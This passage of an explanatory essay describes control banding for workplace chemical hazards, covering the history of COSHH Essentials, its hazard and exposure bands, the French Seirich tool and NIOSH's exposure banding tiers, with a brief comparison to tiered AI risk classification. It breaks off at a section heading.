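# Control banding as a model for tiered AI risk classification

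## What control banding is and why it was invented

Control banding is a method for choosing how to protect workers from hazardous substances without first measuring how much they breathe in. The user sorts a job into one of a few coarse bands, based on how harmful the substance is and how readily it gets into the air, and applies the protection assigned to that band. Protections range from good ventilation for the mildest cases to a sealed process or an expert's visit for the worst. Occupational hygienists, who deal with health hazards at work, developed the method between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, when the older approach of setting a separate numerical limit for every chemical had fallen far behind the number of chemicals.

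### Hazard, exposure, risk and bands

Toluene, a solvent in many paint thinners and glues, illustrates the difference between hazard, exposure and risk. Its hazard is the harm it can do. The vapour causes headaches and dizziness, and heavy exposure over years can damage the nervous system. Exposure is the amount that reaches a person, which for a vapour means the concentration in the air multiplied by the time spent breathing it. Risk is the likelihood of harm, and it depends on both hazard and exposure. An open tray of toluene in a small workshop has the same hazard as a sealed tin on a shelf, but it poses a greater risk because people breathe in more of the vapour.

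An occupational exposure limit is the highest airborne concentration of a substance that an official or expert body judges acceptable for workers, usually averaged over eight hours. Around 2000, the limit for toluene was 50 parts per million (ppm) in Britain, Germany and Sweden and 40 ppm in the Netherlands, according to *Occupational Exposure Limits for Chemicals* (Topping, 2001), by an official of the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator.

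Control banding replaces a substance's single exposure limit with an exposure band, a range of concentrations that is usually tenfold wide, such as 5 to 50 ppm. A hazard band is the group of substances for which that range counts as adequate control. Based on its exposure limit, toluene would be at the top of the 5 to 50 ppm band, in the same group as solvents that must be kept at concentrations several times lower.

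### Too many chemicals, too few limits

Germany had the first exposure limits in the late nineteenth century, and in 1946 the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists published a list covering 148 chemicals, according to *Qualitative Risk Characterization and Management of Occupational Hazards* (2009), a literature review by the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH). The lists grew more slowly than the chemical industry. Galer (1992) cites an estimate of fewer than 1,700 limits worldwide in 1986, when the US government's inventory of industrial chemicals held 65,000 substances. *The NIOSH Occupational Exposure Banding Process for Chemical Risk Management* (Lentz, Seaton and colleagues, 2019) reports that the inventory had passed 85,000 substances, about 1,000 of which had a limit from an authoritative body.

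Ratios like these somewhat overstate the gap, since an inventory includes many substances that hardly anyone handles. Topping's comparison of Britain's roughly 600 limits with the "several thousand" chemicals in regular use is probably fairer, but even then most of those chemicals had no limit.

One problem with exposure limits is that they take a long time to set. Topping describes the British procedure for dimethylaminoethanol, an irritant. A 90-day study in rats had found no ill effects at 8 ppm, but nobody had examined the rats' tissues under a microscope at that concentration, and information on irritation in humans was missing. The experts set the limit at 2 ppm to allow for both gaps. Unions, employers and independent members then had to agree, and a public consultation followed. For the most dangerous substances, the whole process typically took three to five years.

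More money and more committees would not have closed the gap entirely, because for some substances the evidence does not establish a safe level. British experts assumed that carcinogens which damage DNA carry some risk at any dose. Naphthalene, the old mothball ingredient, qualified for neither of the two kinds of limit that Britain then used. Animal tests showed nasal damage at very low concentrations, and the committee could not name a safe level because it could not tell whether the finding applied to humans. But the known effects were not serious enough for the other kind of limit, which was meant for substances with no identifiable safe level.

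A limit is only useful to someone who can check the air against it, which takes sampling equipment and expertise that small firms rarely have. Readings also vary widely, both between workers and for the same worker at different times. From 1988, Britain's Control of Substances Hazardous to Health Regulations (COSHH) nevertheless made the limits, previously working tools for specialists, binding on every employer. HSE later surveyed 1,000 firms that used chemicals, most of them with ten employees or fewer. About two in three respondents said they understood the term "occupational exposure limit", but when asked how they would assess whether they were meeting one, only 12% of the general sample and 28% of the firms that used chemicals every day mentioned monitoring.

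Topping took some comfort from the survey, since most firms were doing something to protect their staff, and concluded that failures came from ignorance more than unwillingness. That conclusion relies on what managers told their own regulator about their conduct, and Topping concedes that HSE had no information on whether the controls were suitable. The finding about ignorance is much firmer. Many small firms also told the regulator that they wanted to hear exactly what they did and did not need to do.

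### Biosafety levels and the drug companies

Drug companies had faced a worse version of the same shortage a decade earlier. In the late 1980s their chemists were producing new compounds faster than toxicologists could study them, and the compounds were becoming more potent. Ader, Farris and Ku (2005), in *Occupational health categorization and compound handling practice systems*, describe how health specialists from five companies (Syntex, Merck, Eli Lilly, Abbott and Upjohn) met every quarter for two years to develop a substitute for compound-by-compound advice.

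Their model came from microbiology. Biologists place each microbe in one of four biosafety levels, each with a fixed set of laboratory equipment and working rules. They do not measure the microbes in the air against a limit, which would make little sense for the worst pathogens because a single organism could in theory cause severe illness. Naumann (2008), in *Control Banding in the Pharmaceutical Industry*, explains why this approach appealed to Merck. Some new cancer drugs could cause genetic damage at low exposures, with effects that might not appear for many years, so toxicologists struggled to find a dose that had no effect.

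The companies adapted the idea to the working environments they already had. Ader and colleagues identified four in their own plants and laboratories: open handling, handling under local exhaust ventilation (an extractor close to the source), containment at the point where dust arises, and complete isolation, for instance in a glove box. Toxicologists then matched familiar compounds to the environment that had kept workers safe, and placed each new compound with the ones it most resembled. Merck's version, which Naumann and colleagues published in 1996, had five categories, and the company later added an intermediate one. Workers may scoop dry powder in the open only in the two mildest categories, and only with an extractor running. In the most severe category, robots or remote equipment do all the handling.

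The five companies had hoped for a single system, but each built its own variant. They had expected their drugs to differ, but were surprised that their equipment and working environments did too.

Naumann says that Merck could write general categories only because it had spent about ten years setting numerical limits and designing facilities to meet them. Without numerical limits, in his view, there is no assurance that a band protects anyone. So the bands summarized measured cases and were extended to unmeasured ones. Ader and colleagues regarded a category as a stopgap until a compound had a proper exposure limit, which then replaced the category as the target.

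### From the chemical industry to COSHH Essentials

The British chemical industry was moving in the same direction. *History and Evolution of Control Banding* (Zalk and Nelson, 2008) identifies a 1992 paper by Chris Money as perhaps the first to link toxicological data directly to a level of control. For plants handling certain carcinogens, Money reduced a six-step ranking of cancer hazard to four steps, each with its own controls, arguing that finer distinctions were impractical. In 1991, Gardner and Oldershaw had compared existing exposure limits with risk phrases, the standard warnings such as "toxic by inhalation" that European law required on chemical labels. They proposed that the phrases could guide control where better information was lacking.

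The Chemical Industries Association, the British trade body, combined these elements in guidelines for its members, for dyes in 1993 and more generally in 1997. Official advice had told firms to set their own working standard wherever no exposure limit existed, but few could because toxicological data and experts were scarce. The 1997 guidelines therefore offered ready-made exposure bands, for use only with substances that had no limit of any kind.

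HSE extended the approach from large companies to small ones. Its staff set out the plan in 1998, in three papers in the *Annals of Occupational Hygiene*. The overview, *An Introduction to a UK Scheme to Help Small Firms* (Russell, Maidment and colleagues, 1998), lists four requirements: the advice had to be practical for small firms, make the best use of existing hazard information, be easy to understand, and be easy to obtain. HSE had considered teaching small firms to set in-house limits but dropped the idea, because firms that did not know about the existing limits were unlikely to derive new ones and then work out which equipment would meet them.

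Brooke's toxicological paper assigned the risk phrases to hazard bands and compared the result with existing health-based limits. Maidment's paper, *Occupational Hygiene Considerations in the Development of a Structured Approach* (1998), explained how to predict which controls a job needs from its hazard band and from how easily the material becomes airborne. Maidment argued for using few factors and settled on four control approaches, the last of which is to call in a specialist.

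Zalk and Nelson credit HSE's work with adding the likelihood of exposure to a scheme that had until then been based only on toxicity. This may be slightly too generous, since NIOSH lists among the forerunners laboratory guidance from the Royal Society of Chemistry that combined hazard with a simple exposure estimate. But written control advice for small firms was new on this scale.

The method appeared in May 1999 as *COSHH Essentials*, a printed pack, and a free web version followed in April 2002. Topping (2002), in *COSHH Essentials*, told the first international workshop on the method that users had completed 25,557 assessments on the web version. By then the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, had joined with the International Occupational Hygiene Association to produce a general version for other countries, the chemical control toolkit, and China and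 Bulgaria were trying out the approach. Oldershaw (2003), in *Control Banding Workshop, 4–5 November 2002, London*, warned other countries not to adopt the British system uncritically, since laws, health surveillance and what counts as a practical solution differ between countries. According to field observations in Indonesia reported by NIOSH, the method may also be too sophisticated for many small enterprises, which often lack the safety data sheets needed to start.

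### The bargain

Control banding gives up precision in exchange for advice that a non-expert can act on. NIOSH traces the earliest schemes to the observation that workers may be exposed to any number of chemicals, but there are only four or five broad ways to protect them. With so few options, a more precise exposure limit often would not change which one to choose. For example, if the safe concentration of a solvent is either 12 ppm or 40 ppm, and the same extractor hood would achieve both, then years of research to establish the right figure would not change what the workshop owner should buy.

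Two substances whose safe concentrations differ almost tenfold can share a band, and the owner can't tell whether the drum holds the more or less toxic one. Equipment performance doesn't fall into neat tenfold steps either. Ader and colleagues point out that air readings around a single type of containment valve can differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on the worker and the individual valve.

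HSE's designers knew that their scheme would get some cases wrong. Russell and colleagues reasoned that demanding too much would cost the scheme credibility and deter employers, while demanding too little would defeat its purpose. They decided to err on the side of caution, so some firms will pay for controls they do not need.

Control banding still depends on the expertise of the supplier who classifies the chemical and the committee that decides which band gets which control, and a mistake by either affects every workshop that relies on their work. Oldershaw concedes that the simplification involves "many value judgements", above all about where generic advice should stop and expert advice begin. This is one reason HSE never presented the tool as sufficient by itself. Completing it does not fulfil an employer's legal duty to assess risks, and the employer must still consider whether to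 monitor the air. In 2009, NIOSH similarly called the method potentially valuable but wanted more development and evaluation before recommending it widely in the United States.

### Risk tiers for AI

Lawmakers and AI companies now sort AI systems and models in a comparable way, into risk tiers that each carry a fixed set of duties or safeguards. The European Union's AI Act places its heaviest duties short of prohibition on "high-risk" systems, and the AI company Anthropic loosely modelled the AI Safety Levels in its safety policy on biosafety levels, which the drug companies also drew on. A workshop owner with an unfamiliar solvent and a regulator faced with a new hiring algorithm both need precautions in place before anyone can measure how much harm to expect. Both fields therefore define a few coarse categories and fix the precautions for each in advance, so that the person on the spot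 has to choose a category rather than measure the risk. Hardly anyone has compared the two directly in print, so the comparison has to be pieced together from hygienists' findings about their bands and, separately, from what lawyers and AI researchers have written about tiers.

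## How COSHH Essentials turns a label and a quantity into a control

To use COSHH Essentials, a workshop owner needs only three facts: the hazard statements on a chemical's safety data sheet, the amount that one job uses, and how dusty the material is or, for a liquid, its boiling point. The tool recommends one of four levels of protection and provides guidance sheets on how to put it in place. HSE still offers the tool on its website and explains the method in a technical guide, *Controlling Exposure to Chemicals* (2017). The hazard statements determine a target concentration in the air. The tool uses the amount and the dustiness or boiling point to predict the concentration workers will breathe, and each control lowers that prediction by a fixed factor. The tool then recommends the least strict control that brings the prediction down to the target.

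### A target from the label

Suppliers must classify a chemical's hazards and put the matching hazard statements, which replaced the older risk phrases, on its label and data sheet. HSE sorts the health-related statements into five hazard bands, groups A to E. Groups A to D each have a target exposure band, given in milligrams per cubic metre of air (mg/m³) for dusts and parts per million (ppm) for vapours.

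| Group | Target for dust (mg/m³) | Target for vapour (ppm) | Examples of hazard statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10 | 50 to 500 | Causes skin irritation; may cause drowsiness or dizziness |
| B | 0.1 to 1 | 5 to 50 | Harmful if inhaled; harmful if swallowed |
| C | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.5 to 5 | Toxic if inhaled; may cause respiratory irritation |
| D | below 0.01 | below 0.5 | Fatal if inhaled; suspected of causing cancer |
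| E | none | none | May cause cancer; may cause allergy or asthma symptoms if inhaled |

HSE applies the top of group A, 10 mg/m³ for dust and 500 ppm for vapour, as a ceiling for every substance, with an exception for occasional short peaks.

If a substance has several statements, the most severe one decides its group. HSE's original 1999 booklet illustrates this with "citox", an invented lacquer ingredient. Citox is harmful on the skin and if swallowed, which would put it in group B, but it irritates the airways, which puts it in group C. It is also in group S, a separate list of substances that damage the skin or eyes on contact. Group S adds advice on gloves and other protective equipment to the controls required for the airborne hazard.

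Similar rules apply to mixtures that a firm makes for itself, but some ingredients count only above a minimum share. An ingredient from group B must make up at least 10% of the mixture to count, and one from group C or D at least 0.05%. Any ingredient from group E puts the whole mixture in group E. HSE makes an exception for mixtures with between 0.1% and 0.5% of a substance that causes asthma, because it found the ordinary rules too strict for them.

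Within the same hazard group, the target range for vapours is much higher by weight than the range for dusts. At the top of the group B range for vapours, 50 ppm, a cubic metre of air holds about 190 mg of toluene. The top of the group B range for dusts is 1 mg per cubic metre. NIOSH describes the pairing of the two ranges as a pragmatic choice by the scheme's designers, since the weight of one ppm of vapour depends on the size of the molecule. Zalk and Nelson point out that this gives dusts a wider margin of safety than vapours. Brooke thought the margin was reassuring for both.

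### A forecast from the amount and the dustiness

How much of a substance gets into the air depends on its physical form and the amount a worker handles. Users judge the dustiness of a solid by eye. Pellets that do not break up count as low, granules and crystals as medium, and fine powders as high.

The equivalent for a liquid is its volatility, how readily it turns to vapour. At room temperature, a liquid that boils above 150 °C has low volatility and one that boils at 50 °C or below has high volatility. Heating makes liquids more volatile, so HSE counts a liquid as highly volatile if its boiling point is no higher than twice the process temperature plus 10 °C. Citox, which boils at 134 °C, therefore has medium volatility at room temperature but high volatility in a vat at 65 °C, where the cut-off is 140 °C.

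The amount used per batch or operation also falls into one of three sizes: grams or millilitres, kilograms or litres, and tonnes or cubic metres. A user who is unsure between two sizes should choose the larger. Three sizes and three degrees of dustiness or volatility make nine combinations, which the designers grouped into four exposure predictor bands. All combinations in a band should produce roughly the same concentration in the air. The table gives the predicted concentrations for solids, in mg/m³.

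| Predictor band | Material and amount | General ventilation | Engineering control | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Grams, low or medium dustiness | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 | below 0.001 |
| 2 | Grams, high dustiness; kilograms or tonnes, low dustiness | 0.1 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.001 to 0.01 |
| 3 | Kilograms, medium or high dustiness | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 |
| 4 | Tonnes, medium or high dustiness | above 10 | 1 to 10 | 0.1 to 1 |

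For liquids the forecasts are in ppm.

| Predictor band | Material and amount | General ventilation | Engineering control | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Millilitres, low volatility | below 5 | below 0.5 | below 0.05 |
| 2 | Millilitres, medium or high volatility; litres or cubic metres, low volatility | 5 to 50 | 0.5 to 5 | 0.05 to 0.5 |
| 3 | Litres, medium or high volatility; cubic metres, medium volatility | 50 to 500 | 5 to 50 | 0.5 to 5 |
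| 4 | Cubic metres, high volatility | above 500 | 50 to 500 | 5 to 50 |

### Tenfold steps between controls

Each row rests on the assumption that a control approach leaves a tenth of the exposure that the next weaker one does. General ventilation, the baseline, means a well-aired room and good working habits. Engineering control is mostly local exhaust ventilation, anything from a well-placed hood to a partial enclosure, and should reduce exposure tenfold from that baseline. Containment means a full enclosure in which small breaches may happen, and should reduce exposure a hundredfold.

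HSE describes these factors as precautionary in many cases. They are the same for every process and material. That is a strong assumption, and hygienists who have since compared it with air measurements report mixed results.

One row of the liquids table above is uncertain. For cubic metres of a highly volatile liquid, HSE's 2017 guide gives forecasts of 5 to 500 ppm with engineering control and 0.5 to 5 ppm with containment. The table instead uses the figures from Maidment's 1998 paper, as reproduced by NIOSH, because they fit the tenfold pattern. The guide's figures don't, and are probably a misprint. The difference affects the advice for a group B liquid, which has a target of 5 to 50 ppm, because Maidment's forecasts lead to containment and the guide's lead to engineering control. HSE's published tool gives containment, which the guide explains as extra caution.

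### A worked case

Suppose a workshop mixes batches from 25 kg sacks of a granular substance whose data sheet lists the statement "Toxic if inhaled". That statement belongs to group C, so the target is 0.01 to 0.1 mg/m³. Granules have medium dustiness and the firm handles them by the kilogram, which puts the job in predictor band 3.

With general ventilation, the predicted exposure is 1 to 10 mg/m³, a hundred times the target. With local exhaust, it is 0.1 to 1 mg/m³, ten times the target. With containment, it is 0.01 to 0.1 mg/m³, which matches the target, so the user chooses containment. If the predicted exposure for a weaker control had fallen within or below the target range, the user would have chosen that control.

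The owner then gets a control guidance sheet for the task. HSE organised the sheets by operation, such as weighing, mixing or emptying sacks, because many trades share these operations. In 1998, Russell and colleagues described a plan for about 60 sheets, and ten years later Zalk and Nelson counted about 300. The early sheets were two pages long, with a simple drawing of the equipment, advice on maintenance and training, and a checklist for the worker.

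The recommended control for a substance changes greatly with its dustiness or the amount used. The next table lists HSE's recommendations for solids in group C.

| Amount | Low dustiness | Medium dustiness | High dustiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grams | General ventilation | General ventilation | Engineering control |
| Kilograms | Engineering control | Containment | Containment |
| Tonnes | Engineering control | Expert advice | Expert advice |

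A laboratory weighing out a few grams of the granules could work in an ordinary well-ventilated room, while a factory that uses tonnes of them needs a specialist. If the workshop bought the substance as pellets, it would not need the enclosure, and HSE encourages users to look for such substitutions before they buy equipment.

Every scale in the scheme moves in tenfold steps, so the lookup reduces to addition. Groups A to D count as 1 to 4, and the score is the group number plus the predictor band number, minus 3. A score of 1 or less means general ventilation, 2 means engineering control, 3 means containment, and anything higher means consulting an expert. The granules score 3 + 3 − 3 = 3, so they need containment. HSE departs from this sum in a few cells, always by making the control one level stricter. One is the cell for a few litres of a very volatile group A liquid, where later tests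 showed that general ventilation was not enough.

Because the two scales are added, moving a job by one band on either scale usually changes the control by one level. A small difference in what the user enters can therefore change the control for a job near a cut-off.

COSHH Essentials adjusts for time only at the end. If a job takes less than 15 minutes a day, the recommended control drops one level, from containment to engineering control or from engineering control to general ventilation. Suppose the workshop's mixing takes ten minutes a day. With local exhaust, the airborne concentration is at most 1 mg/m³ during the job, or about 0.02 mg/m³ averaged over an eight-hour day, which is within the group C target.

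This arithmetic works for harm that builds up with the daily dose. It is weaker for a substance that injures people within minutes, and the 2017 guide does not distinguish between these two kinds of harm. Cost was also a factor, because HSE's committee judged that a short job did not justify the same effort as a long one. Maidment originally set the threshold at 30 minutes.

### Why there are only four controls

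According to Zalk and Nelson, Maidment argued that although risk can in theory be divided into many levels, each added level makes the tool more complicated for the manager of a small firm, who may then not use it at all. Fewer levels, however, match controls to risks less closely.

The inputs would not support a much finer scale anyway. A 2 kg batch and a 200 kg batch fall into the same size category, and two people may well disagree on whether a powder's dustiness is medium or high. Spacing the controls by factors of two or three instead of ten would give the user a false impression of accuracy.

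Maidment chose a few inputs that a small firm can find out without help, but exposure researchers knew more about other factors. A 1999 review by Burstyn and Teschke, which NIOSH summarises, covered 45 studies of what determines workers' exposure. Most had examined tasks, equipment, surroundings and existing controls. The amount of product had received little attention, and its physical properties even less.

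### Where judgement stands in for data

The hazard groups are the best-supported part of the scheme. Brooke compared their target exposure ranges with recent British or German official limits, based on health evidence, for 111 substances. The limit was below the whole target range for only two substances, both vapours.

This is somewhat less reassuring than it sounds, because for 58 of the 111 the limit lay inside the target range. If a solvent's limit is 12 ppm and its target range is 5 to 50 ppm, a workshop with 40 ppm in the air meets the target but exceeds the limit. According to NIOSH, Germany's equivalent tool, EMKG, allows for this by letting employers either use the band that contains the limit, which they must then support with air measurements, or use the next stricter band without measuring.

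The forecasts have less evidence behind them. A working group of HSE's Advisory Committee on Toxic Substances used professional judgement to decide which combinations of amount and dustiness belong together and what concentration each control would leave. Its members then compared the forecasts with published measurements where any existed, and relied on peer review for the rest. Maidment had great difficulty finding good measurements. Many reports also seemed to describe several controls running at once, so a reading could not be attributed to any one of them. Maidment's paper calls the model empirical, but experts mostly filled in the table from experience.

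The working group did have that experience, since it included people who had written earlier industry schemes and spent years matching substances to equipment. But the peer reviewers were not independent of the scheme's developers. Zalk and Nelson list Brooke among the reviewers, along with Money, whose 1992 paper was one of the scheme's forerunners.

In its instruction to inspectors, HSE says small firms tested the scheme extensively to make sure they could use it. Such tests cannot show whether the air in their workshops was clean enough. HSE still told the inspectors it was confident that the advice would lead to adequate control in "the vast majority of situations".

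Containment has the least supporting evidence of the three equipment levels. In 2017, about eighteen years after the launch, HSE reported independent checks of some scenarios with general ventilation and engineering control, and said that validation of the containment scenarios was continuing. The control for the granules in the worked case comes from the containment part of the table.

### Group E and the expert

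Group E has no target because its substances have no known safe level. They damage genes, cause cancer by doing so, or trigger airway allergies. *Identifying Control Approaches* (2025), guidance from Britain's Ministry of Defence, reserves the expert level for the same kind of substance.

NIOSH lists three considerations behind the grouping: how serious the effect is, how much exposure it takes to cause it, and whether a threshold dose exists. Group E is therefore not simply the next step up in severity from group D. "Fatal if inhaled" is in group D because a poison can kill at a tiny dose and still have a smaller dose that does no harm. "Suspected of causing cancer" is also in group D, while "Suspected of causing genetic defects" is in group E.

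HSE chose to send any amount of a group E substance to an expert. The designers could instead have given the group a numerical exposure range, since one of Maidment's tables matches it with the lowest forecasts in the scheme, below 0.001 mg/m³ for dust and below 0.05 ppm for vapour. Under the ordinary rule, a few grams of a granular carcinogen in a sealed enclosure would then have passed.

Other substances can also need the expert's advice when even containment leaves too much in the air, as with tonnes of a medium-dusty solid in group C or kilograms of one in group D.

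HSE's guidance sheets for the expert level differ in kind from the others, covering general principles, health checks for asthma and dermatitis, air sampling, and urine tests for isocyanates, which are ingredients of some paints and foams. Small firms that use substances the scheme cannot band therefore still need the measurements that control banding was meant to spare them.

### What the tool leaves out

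Most of the tool's exclusions follow from its reliance on suppliers' labels. It does not cover wood dust, grain dust, or the fumes from welding and soldering, because no supplier sells these hazards and so they have no label. It also excludes pesticides, medicines and veterinary products, which come under other laws and lack the standard statements. Lead and asbestos, which have their own regulations, are excluded too, as are biological agents.

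Russell and colleagues accepted these gaps because they judged that enough labelled chemicals were still in daily use to make the scheme worthwhile. HSE later wrote separate sheets for silica dust, which is released by cutting and grinding stone.

The forecasts apply only to solids and liquids, so the tool also cannot handle gases or liquids above their boiling point. The propellant in a spray can is a gas, which stops the assessment, so HSE advises users to ignore it and enter the boiling point of the most volatile remaining ingredient. Spraying in general puts far more material into the air than the forecasts assume, and where no special sheet exists, HSE advises a stricter control than the tool gives. A few solids, such as naphthalene and iodine, also evaporate, so the user has to run both the dust and the vapour assessments and follow the stricter result.

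### A French tool that ranks jobs instead

*A control banding method for chemical risk assessment in occupational settings* (Aachimi, Marc and colleagues, 2023) describes the method behind Seirich, free software from INRS, the French institute for research on workplace safety. Seirich has more than 30,000 users. Like COSHH Essentials, it sorts the hazard statements on a label into five classes, but its output is a priority for action (red, orange or green) instead of a control.

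For inhaled substances, the Seirich software assigns a number to each of up to five features of the job: the physical state of the material, how open the process is, the existing ventilation, the daily amount and the duration. It multiplies these numbers to get an exposure score, then multiplies that by a hazard score.

In Seirich, the user enters the existing ventilation, whereas HSE's tool prescribes ventilation as its result. Seirich counts duration only if the substance's worst effect comes from repeated exposure, a distinction HSE's 15-minute rule does not make. Seirich also covers gases, as well as dusts and fumes that arise during work. A panel of more than 20 experts assigned hazard classes to these dusts and fumes by consensus.

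HSE's scheme gives one step of hazard the same weight as one step of exposure, while both the 2000 and current versions of the French method give hazard more weight. NIOSH gives the formula for the 2000 version: the score is 10^(D−1) × 3.16^(E−1), where the hazard class D and the exposure class E both run from 1 to 5. Since 3.16 is roughly the square root of ten, one step of hazard raises the score about as much as two steps of exposure. A product in hazard class 4 and exposure class 1 scores 1,000, about the same as one in hazard class 2 and exposure class 5.

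INRS tried the method in 2019 at a company that insulates the outside walls of houses. Workers filled gaps between insulation boards with an expanding foam or a silicone sealant. The two products fell into the same class for every exposure feature, but the foam may cause asthma and the sealant had no hazard statement, so the method rated the foam red and the sealant green. COSHH Essentials would have called for expert advice on the foam straight away.

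The dust from sanding and drilling the walls, which COSHH Essentials does not cover, was also rated red. A hygienist from the public health insurance service then reviewed the ranking and drew up the plan. The company had to replace the foam and two other products. The hygienist recommended masks against the dust because extraction equipment was impractical outdoors.

The French and HSE schemes also sort hazards differently. The highest French class holds substances that have lethal effects or cause asthma, with carcinogens one class below. HSE puts carcinogens in group E and "Fatal if inhaled" one group lower, in D. Aachimi and colleagues explain that there is no reference method for assigning statements to bands, and that the choice reflects the training and experience of whoever makes it.

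## What banding does when the hazard data are missing

COSHH Essentials and the French Seirich software start from the hazard statements on a label, but many substances have none, either because tests found no hazard or because nobody ran any. HSE's web tool put all such substances in its lowest hazard band. NIOSH withholds a band until someone finds more data, and designers of tools for nanomaterials assume a hazard close to the worst. These defaults matter most for new substances, which toxicologists have had little time to study.

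### HSE's web tool treated a blank as harmless

Jones and Nicas (2006), in *Evaluation of COSHH Essentials for Vapor Degreasing and Bag Filling Operations*, applied the tool to two common industrial jobs, cleaning metal parts in solvent vapour and filling bags with powder. They took the substances from NIOSH investigations of American workplaces and looked up their risk phrases.

A British database held the official phrases for six of the seven solvents but only four of the 19 bagged substances. The researchers filled some gaps by comparing toxicity data with the European criteria for each phrase, and others by searching the web for manufacturers' data sheets. Four substances still had no phrase after this search, which a workshop owner would probably have abandoned much earlier.

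If a user entered no phrase, the tool assigned the substance to band A, whatever the reason the phrase was missing. Jones and Nicas give three possible reasons. Starch dust has no phrase because studies indicate no health effects. Freon 113, a solvent, can disturb the heart's rhythm, but it was unclear which phrase, if any, covered that effect. For oiled sulfur compounds, which one plant was bagging, the researchers could find no toxicity studies.

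The tool recommended general ventilation for the sulfur compounds. If a test had put them in group C, the same amount and dustiness would have required containment, and the target concentration would have been a hundred times lower. Jones and Nicas had no evidence for a stricter group and used group A themselves.

Zeranol, a growth promoter for livestock, shows how the default could fail even when the harm is known. It acts like the hormone oestrogen and can cause breast growth in men, but its effects fit none of the phrases. The tool's default would have put it in band A if HSE's scheme did not exclude veterinary medicines.

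HSE has since withdrawn the interactive version, which was to close on 31 January 2025 according to a notice on HSE's *COSHH e-tool* page. The advice sheets were to stay online. HSE's 2017 guide, for anyone now working by hand, has no rule for a single substance without hazard statements. Its routine for mixtures still uses the low default, putting a mixture in group A if no other rule applies, so an untested ingredient does not affect the result.

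HSE's FAQ page advises users to ask the supplier for any information missing from a data sheet, and to contact the local HSE office if the supplier refuses. That helps if the supplier is holding back test results, but not if the tests were never done.

### NIOSH asks how much anyone knows

NIOSH's 2019 process, which Lentz and colleagues describe, is for substances that have no exposure limit. It produces a target range of airborne concentrations but doesn't recommend equipment, so NIOSH does not count it as control banding. NIOSH and HSE both label their bands A to E, but the same letter stands for a different range in each system.

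| Band | HSE, dust (mg/m³) | NIOSH, dust (mg/m³) | HSE, vapour (ppm) | NIOSH, vapour (ppm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10 | above 10 | 50 to 500 | above 100 |
| B | 0.1 to 1 | 1 to 10 | 5 to 50 | 10 to 100 |
| C | 0.01 to 0.1 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.5 to 5 | 1 to 10 |
| D | below 0.01 | 0.01 to 0.1 | below 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 |
| E | none | 0.01 or less | none | 0.1 or less |

The process has three tiers, which are levels of evidence, not of risk. A safety generalist can do Tier 1 using the hazard codes on a data sheet. In Tier 2, an occupational hygienist searches a prescribed list of reviews, mostly by public agencies. This may take several hours per substance. In Tier 3, a toxicologist or an experienced hygienist reads the original studies.

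Every tier covers nine kinds of harm, or endpoints: cancer, reproductive harm, damage to particular organs, genetic damage, airway allergy, skin allergy, acute poisoning, skin damage and eye damage. Each endpoint with data gets its own band, and the most stringent one becomes the substance's band.

Tier 1 never assigns band A or B, because Lentz and colleagues do not trust hazard codes alone to justify the high concentrations those bands allow. A substance without health-related codes gets no band, whether nobody has evaluated it or an evaluation led to no code, and the user has to go on to Tier 2.

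Chloral hydrate, an old sedative, is NIOSH's worked example for Tier 1. It has no exposure limit and three relevant hazard codes, for "Toxic if swallowed", "Causes skin irritation" and "Causes serious eye irritation". Each code leads to band C, so the substance goes in that band, with a target of 0.1 to 1 mg/m³ for dust. Under HSE's scheme, "Toxic if swallowed" also leads to group C, but HSE's target for that group is ten times lower.

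Chloral hydrate has no hazard codes for cancer, reproduction, organ damage, genetic damage or allergy. Tier 1 ignores these blanks, so the band would be the same whether tests had cleared the substance or nobody had run them. The rule against assigning bands A and B partly makes up for this, because even a substance with only mild known effects gets a fairly strict target.

### The data score

Tier 2 has an explicit test for whether there is enough information. The user awards points for each endpoint that has usable data.

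| Endpoint | Points if data exist |
|---|---|
| Cancer | 20 or 30 |
| Reproductive harm | 30 |
| Organ damage from repeated exposure | 30 |
| Allergy of the airways | 10 |
| Genetic damage | 5 |
| Allergy of the skin | 5 |
| Acute poisoning | 5 |
| Skin damage | 5 |
| Eye damage | 5 |

The points reflect the kinds of data available, not the number of studies. Lentz and colleagues compare two substances with nine studies each. A substance whose studies cover all nine endpoints scores the maximum of 125, while one with eight studies on acute poisoning and one on genetic damage scores 10.

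A substance needs a score of at least 30 for a Tier 2 band. If it scores lower, the user either goes on to Tier 3 or uses the Tier 1 band, if there is one. For example, chloral hydrate would score 15 if the only data were on the three endpoints behind its Tier 1 band. The user would then have to consult a toxicologist or stay with band C.

Lentz and colleagues set the threshold of 30 by professional judgement, to prevent anyone from banding a substance on short-term effects alone. They write that reaching 30 takes data on cancer, reproduction or organ damage, but the other six endpoints add up to 35, so a substance with data on all six would pass even if nobody had studied the three most important ones. Few substances are likely to have that combination.

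A bigger weakness is that one study can be enough to put a substance in the mildest band, A. Suppose rats breathe a dust for months and show no organ damage at 40 mg/m³. By the cut-offs in CDC's *Tier 2 Resources*, a worksheet from NIOSH's parent agency, that result supports band A. It also scores 30 points, which meets the minimum in the 2019 report, although the worksheet requires more than 30. Under the report's rule, the dust therefore goes in band A with eight endpoints blank. The minimum score helps prevent banding on very little data, but once a substance has passed, missing data make a milder band more likely.

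If any endpoint leads to band E, the minimum score does not apply and the substance goes in band E, even if little else is known about it. Lentz and colleagues reason that when there are signs of high toxicity, users should apply the strictest band until more data arrive.

NIOSH also distinguishes a negative result from a missing one, which HSE's web tool did not. A substance that the International Agency for Research on Cancer judges probably not carcinogenic gets band A and 30 points for cancer, while one it finds "not classifiable" gets no band and no points. Conflicting results usually put a substance in the middle of the scale. For genetic damage, negative tests lead to band A, mixed ones to band C and positive ones to band E.

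The band can also depend on which agency's classification the user finds. A substance that the international agency calls possibly carcinogenic goes in band E, but one that the US Environmental Protection Agency calls a possible human carcinogen goes in band D.

NIOSH found that its Tier 2 bands were at least as strict as existing exposure limits for 98% of the substances it checked. But substances with exposure limits are usually well studied, so the check is only weak evidence of how well the process works for the poorly studied substances NIOSH designed it for.

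### Borrowing a band from the ordinary material

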